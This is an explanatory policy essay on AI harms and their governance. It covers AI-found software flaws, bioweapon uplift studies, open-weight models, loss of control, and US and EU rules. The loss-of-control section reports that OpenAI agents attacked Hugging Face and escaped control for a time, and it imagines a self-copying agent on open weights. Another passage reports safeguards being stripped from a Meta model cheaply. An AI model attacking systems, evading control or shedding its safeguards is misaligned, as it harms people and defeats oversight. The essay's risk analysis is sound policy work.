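In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported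 to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November.

These numbers make the repairs look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic later counted 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed fixes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). About 12 percent had confirmed fixes, compared with 4 percent in VulnCheck's count, though the two counts may use different rules.

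Even 12 percent leaves a large backlog, and both Anthropic and the software's maintainers have too few people to check the reports. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Maintainers then have to check the reports again, and the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 it received. Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired gives limited protection. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which suggests that other people, some of whom could be attackers, often find the same flaws.

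In 2024 researchers noticed several bugs in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, but thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to show that attackers could. The PHP Foundation spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it published them on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

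Attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Operators of the Mirai network of hijacked devices soon joined in (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). But as of 26 October, the only successful attacks the security analyst Sanabria knew of were on decoy servers, and as far as he could tell, none of the publicly available attack programs worked. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted.

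The alarm could have been justified even though no disaster followed, because it helped persuade people to install the fix. Whittaker credits both the secret preparation and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit and many servers remain unrepaired. A flaw that was easier to exploit in equally common software could have caused a disaster.

Courts and legislatures are too slow to stop an attack that begins four days after an announcement, but that alone does not put cyberattacks beyond ordinary regulation. Much of the backlog comes from a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs, and a government could pay for more of them or require companies that profit from open-source software to do so. A good part of the problem is therefore neglect, by the test of whether a willing and well-funded agency could reduce the harm in time. VulnCheck's researcher believes that AI currently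 helps defenders more than attackers. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects that AI will eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk" whose length nobody knows.

### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

Attacks on computers produce data every day, but researchers have to study biological weapons through substitutes, such as written tests and harmless laboratory exercises.

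In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model, all 13 AI models tested scored between 48 and 61 percent on written questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Human experts scored 31 percent. The report warns that another of its tests, on practical virology, measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack, and the same caution applies to these questions.

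In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with this knowledge at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical training worked on longer programming and design problems, each with either AI models or only the internet. Participants with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

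The result was very different in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

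Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Its confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks and usually got further before failing. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

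The two studies are compatible if AI supplies knowledge but not practical skill. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard these directly, for example by screening DNA orders. More than 90 percent of the novices failed even though the researchers had given them a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build.

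There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites later work in which models could accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to the review, trained biologists, who already have practical skills, will probably gain more in speed, breadth and help with failed experiments than in new basic skills. The published trials provide much less evidence about trained scientists, and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a government scientist.

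Anthropic and OpenAI have rated their models' biological risks cautiously, without claiming to have proved the danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, partly because trials had shown that it helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Two months later, OpenAI began to treat an agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Meta says its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of requests about biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). That rate comes from a set of test questions and doesn't show how long the model would hold out against a determined user.

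A small effect could still matter because a pandemic does so much harm. If a deliberate pandemic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $12.5 trillion, the estimate for Covid-19, the expected loss would be $12.5 billion a year. If AI made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, that loss would grow by $5 billion. These numbers only illustrate the scale, since the 1.4 comes from single laboratory tasks and nobody has measured the effect on a whole attack.

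### What happens once a model is public?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its safeguards. It gives up all three when it publishes the model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and alter it. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe a 2023 experiment with a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. Researchers removed its safeguards for about $200, and it then answered questions about pandemic viruses that it had previously refused.

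The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The estimate is listed in the references of *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to dangerous biological requests. A rule that restricts access only to closed models therefore delays access to similar capabilities by about four months. Anthropic, for instance, sorts users of its bug-finding models into three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. If the average gap applied to the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026, attackers could have had a similar open-weight model from August, without needing the company's approval.

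Four months gives defenders time to find and repair many software flaws first, since it is nearly three times the 43 days a typical organisation takes to install a fix. It is much too short for most laws. Even the American policy on DNA screening, which needed no new statute, allows almost a year between publication and full effect. Software repairs can also make a published model less dangerous, as they did with the Shadow Brokers' tool, but people cannot be protected against a new virus in the same way.

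The four-month gap is an average over general ability, and it may be wider for the most dangerous skills because a developer can leave sensitive biology out of the training data. Large models need expensive hardware, which deters some would-be attackers. Open models also let independent researchers study AI and let small organisations defend themselves without depending on a few companies. The known harm from open models has mostly been familiar offences such as fake sexual images, rather than catastrophes.

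An agency can control this harm only before the model is published. Few developers can train a leading model, so there are few companies to oversee, but they are in several countries and an agency has only one chance to check each model. After publication, the harm happens quickly and is hard to reverse. It is also hard to trace, because no company keeps a record of what people do with their private copies.

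### Loss of control

Loss of human control over an AI system is lasting if the system keeps acting against people's wishes and nobody can shut it down. This has not happened. OpenAI temporarily lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but could stop them because they depended on OpenAI's computers.

A worse case would combine such a loss of control with open weights. An agent running on computers that no identifiable company controls could copy itself, and there might be nobody to sue or give orders to. This case would score high on agency, speed and irreversibility, but those scores deserve little confidence because nobody has observed such a system.

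### Should governments regulate AI itself?

Most AI law deals with one use at a time, such as hiring or medicine. Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that this approach misses rare, extreme harms. He finds that the American and European proposals of the time paid too little attention to general-purpose models, whose faults can spread to every product built on them. The proposals also neglected the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and damage to whole institutions, such as worsening political polarisation. No hiring or medical regulator would be responsible for such harms.

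Kolt proposes that regulators anticipate large harms, use several unrelated strategies in case one fails, choose strategies they can scale up, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. The final version of Europe's AI Act has since closed part of the first gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

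Arbel and colleagues go further and want governments to oversee AI as a technology, starting during research and development. They point out that models acquire abilities their developers did not plan, that nobody fully understands how they work, and that people can copy them cheaply. A regulator who waits for a particular use may therefore act only after the dangerous ability has spread. The four-month gap makes this argument stronger than it was when they wrote.

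The main objection is that such rules rest on harms nobody has seen. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that precaution is sometimes justified but demand stronger reasons for it, because the predicted harm may never occur. They also worry that the restrictions would have no natural stopping point, since keeping dangerous abilities scarce would mean controlling open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They cite a 1995 bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against knowingly helping someone commit a crime.

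That narrower law is a good model for punishing an individual who gives instructions to a bomber, but it would not reach a developer who publishes a model for everyone without knowing which users are planning an attack. Requiring a harm to happen first is also too strict a standard of evidence when society could not survive or reverse that harm. But the objection does limit the case for overseeing AI as a technology. Hiring software can also be opaque and have unplanned abilities, and courts can deal with biased hiring. The argument for acting early has to be made separately for each harm, and it is strongest for biological weapons and for models that nobody can recall once they are released.

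### Scores for the main AI harms

Confidence means how sure one can be of the answer in the previous column. Job losses and unreliable information get low confidence because researchers still disagree about how large the harm is.

| Harm | Speed of diffusion | Irreversibility | Attribution | Agency | Can ordinary institutions control it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring and lending | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Yes | High |
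| Injuries linked to chatbots | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Yes, but late and at great expense | Medium |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Medium | Low | High | Low | Mostly, through banks and telephone companies | Medium |
| Sexual images made without consent | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Partly, through platforms and AI services | Medium |
| Job losses | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Yes, if legislatures choose to act | Low |
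| Unreliable information | High | Medium | High | Low | Unclear | Low |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Partly, if someone pays for faster repairs | Medium |
| An epidemic started with AI's help | Medium | High | High | Low | Only before an attack | Medium |
| Serious misuse of open-weight models | High | High | High | Medium | Only before publication | Medium |
| Lasting loss of control over AI agents | High | High | Medium | High | Probably not once it has happened | Low |

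## If a harm is beyond ordinary regulation, what should replace it?

An AI harm that governments can control only in advance, or perhaps not at all, does not automatically justify emergency powers. The courts could not deal with lead in petrol, but an agency did so under ordinary law, and society could tolerate losing control of encryption. A government that wants to go further should have to show that the harm would be intolerable and that the new power would reduce it more than a milder measure could.

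### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it guards against a harm not yet seen, it burdens people not responsible for that harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government, for example by executive order. The essay describes a spectrum, in which one mark can be enough to make an intervention extraordinary but each further mark calls for a stronger justification. Precaution is also harder to justify if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.

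The US government's handling of new AI models in the summer of 2026 had all three. On 2 June President Trump signed an order telling security agencies to build a secret benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for reviewing unreleased models, according to Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). Ten days later the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). OpenAI then restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

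A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both call the result licensing in all but name. The administration finished its detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered.

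Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing that had no basis in a statute. A government request is harder to challenge. A company that needs the government's goodwill may agree to something no judge would order, and then no court decides whether the request was lawful.

### Why uranium was easier to control

Nonproliferation means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a capability, and nuclear weapons are the main precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the form that sustains a chain reaction, while the uranium in a bomb is usually about 90 percent that form. Enriching uranium that far takes a specialised plant, which inspectors can look for. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised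 not to build nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Limiting the spread was feasible because enriched uranium is so hard to make. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could also defeat controls on AI all at once.

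Advanced chips are something of a bottleneck, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept American limits on chip exports as a modest intervention but doubt that they can keep dangerous abilities scarce. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that any AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in three years. Chip controls can therefore affect who gets a capability first but cannot keep it from others for long.

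### Thompson's case for restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes the other side in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He admires *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. He agrees that the job market so far fits their view, since even radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace, are growing in number. But he asks what happens if the comparison is wrong. He remarks that cars changed the world without ever turning themselves into more powerful machines, whereas AI may soon build better AI without people. Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark has put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60 percent.

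Thompson considers AI abnormal because its dangerous abilities emerge without warning, even to its developers. In a passage quoted by Kapoor and Narayanan, he says he can understand a plan for the government to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. He does not specify the restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had to work out for themselves what the plan would involve.

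Winter and Bullock share his premise, writing in *Radical Optionality* that AI systems may have capabilities their creators do not know about at first. But the premise supports testing more directly than it supports a ban on sales, because officials won't know what a model can do either until somebody tests it. Tests will miss some abilities, which is a much better reason to restrict open-weight models than closed ones, because a company cannot recall a model once its weights are published. A ban on sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible.

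### Are a few months worth having?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction can delay public access to a dangerous capability by a few months at most. They still accept that good voluntary evaluations before release could help by giving defenders more time to prepare. The benefit depends on how defenders use that time.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 equally serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have a model just as good in four months. If defenders get the new model at once and repair 200 flaws a month, the delay removes 80 percent of the danger, leaving 200 flaws for attackers to find. If defenders repair only 20 a month, the same delay removes 8 percent and leaves 920.

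Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried this in 2026 without a government order. Its members included JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Months later, though, only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had counted in open-source projects had confirmed fixes. The delay helped, but it would have helped much more if there had been more people to write fixes. Money spent on defence therefore makes each month of restriction more valuable, although Kapoor and Narayanan present resilience largely as an alternative to restriction.

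A four-month delay helps less against biological weapons, because a new vaccine or screening rule usually takes longer than that, but it still postpones the danger. In the earlier illustration, AI added $5 billion a year to the expected loss from a deliberate pandemic, so the delay would avoid about $1.7 billion. Holding back an entire model would cost more than it saved if users lost over $1.7 billion of benefits in those months. Blocking only its answers about dangerous biology would cost far less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Such a block would do little for an open-weight model, because users can remove it, so the choice for these models may be between delaying the whole model and not delaying it at all.

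### Matching the remedy to the failure

Each instrument makes up for a different weakness in ordinary institutions.

| Instrument | Criterion it mainly answers | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Irreversibility | An agency can act before anyone has a copy | Tests miss some abilities, and a slow agency delays safe models |
| Compulsory insurance | Irreversibility, in part | Money is available for losses the developer could not pay | Somebody must trace the loss to the developer |
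| Caps on the pace of scaling | Speed of diffusion | Institutions have more time to learn | Foreign developers may ignore them |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | Agency | A victim need not show that a person chose the action | The developer must be known and able to pay |
| Public spending on defences | Attribution and irreversibility | Defences work whoever attacks, and limit the damage | Many separate bodies have to act |

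How well an approval requirement works depends on the agency that gives the approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In its example, if each of about five leading developers submitted six models a year and a team took two months to test one, CAISI would need five teams. With four, the backlog would grow by six models a year. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

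Ball prefers private assessors because he doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The assessors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because companies now update their models almost weekly. This would cover testing like OpenAI's, which a check at release would miss. But if the certificates proved worthless, the public would have lost the deterrent of lawsuits and gained nothing in return. The Institute for Security and Technology disagrees with Ball about liability and thinks developers' other duties will have little force without it.

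**Insurance.** In the article discussed earlier, Trout argues that the law should make a few major AI developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, rather than impose a broad and permissive insurance requirement. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. If five developers owned equal shares of a mutual and one caused a $10 billion accident, each would pay $2 billion, so each would have a reason to inspect the other four. They would also have more reason to fund safety research, which Trout thinks they neglect because rivals can use the results for free. He would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because that company would still bear its own losses.

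American nuclear power already works somewhat like this. Operators carry private insurance and must share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, up to a total of about $16 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan roughly ten times as much, so even a large pool can run out. An AI insurer would also have no past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and its inspections might do more good than its payments.

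**Caps.** A limit on how fast developers scale up would give every other institution more time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems suggest that it works best where a regulator can check that companies obey. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. He is backing a more modest bill that would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems can improve themselves. But Thompson (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that most people who sign such letters go back to building more powerful models. A binding cap would test whether their employers are willing to slow down, and would keep any one company from losing ground by doing so alone.

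To strengthen defences, Kapoor and Narayanan propose public spending to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward experts who report them. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures do not require identifying the attacker or controlling AI. But compulsory screening shares two features with the interventions they oppose, so the line between resilience and extraordinary intervention is less clear than they suggest.

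They also admit that governments have been bad at building resilience. It requires legislatures, agencies and many local organisations to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This seriously weakens their argument, because resilience measures can't protect anyone if they aren't funded. But a government too disorganised to fund hospital security may not run a good licensing system either.

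### The law in December 2026

Europe has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order its provider to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly address the speed criterion, because the Commission no longer has to wait for a new law to act. They help less with irreversibility once a model is public.

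The United States has no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth proposal below, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | Criterion it mainly answers |
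|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Irreversibility |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Irreversibility |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, CAISI can limit the growth of capabilities, and developers are liable for models' unintended actions against others | Speed, irreversibility and agency |
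| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pauses advanced development | Agency and irreversibility |

None of these provisions would help an investigator trace harm done with a private copy of an open-weight model.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four that would have models tested before companies use them internally. OpenAI lost control of its agents during internal use. The Act is still a discussion draft, and only one Republican has backed it. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, more than four times the average time lag between closed and open models.

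As of September 2026, Congress had no timetable for voting on the superintelligence ban or two other AI bills, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

Meanwhile the United States relies on voluntary pledges from AI companies. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

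### Mistakes in both directions

A government may allow an irreversible harm if it restricts too little, but restricting too much takes useful tools from people who would never have misused them. Amodei thinks binding rules will be necessary but warns that they can backfire or coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. Restrictions may also fail to reduce the danger if development moves elsewhere. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the American limits could slow innovation at home and help Chinese competitors.

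Powers can also outlast the reason for them. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War, and in 2022 President Biden used it to speed up the supply of baby formula. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the same law as a tool a president might use against AI companies. They fear that treating each new technology as abnormal would expand government powers permanently. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

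The estimated cost of any restriction should include the risk that it lasts longer than planned. Suppose a restriction costs the public $1 billion a month and officials plan to lift it after four months, for a total of $4 billion. If there is a 10 percent chance that it will stay for ten years instead, the expected cost rises by nearly $12 billion to $15.6 billion, and most of that total comes from the chance that nobody ends the restriction.

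A legislature can reduce that chance by making the power expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it, and by publishing the test a model must fail before officials may block it. Courts can then check whether officials applied the test. These safeguards would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when the administration worked under rules that outsiders could not read. They also make it safer to act early, because a mistaken restriction is less likely to become permanent.
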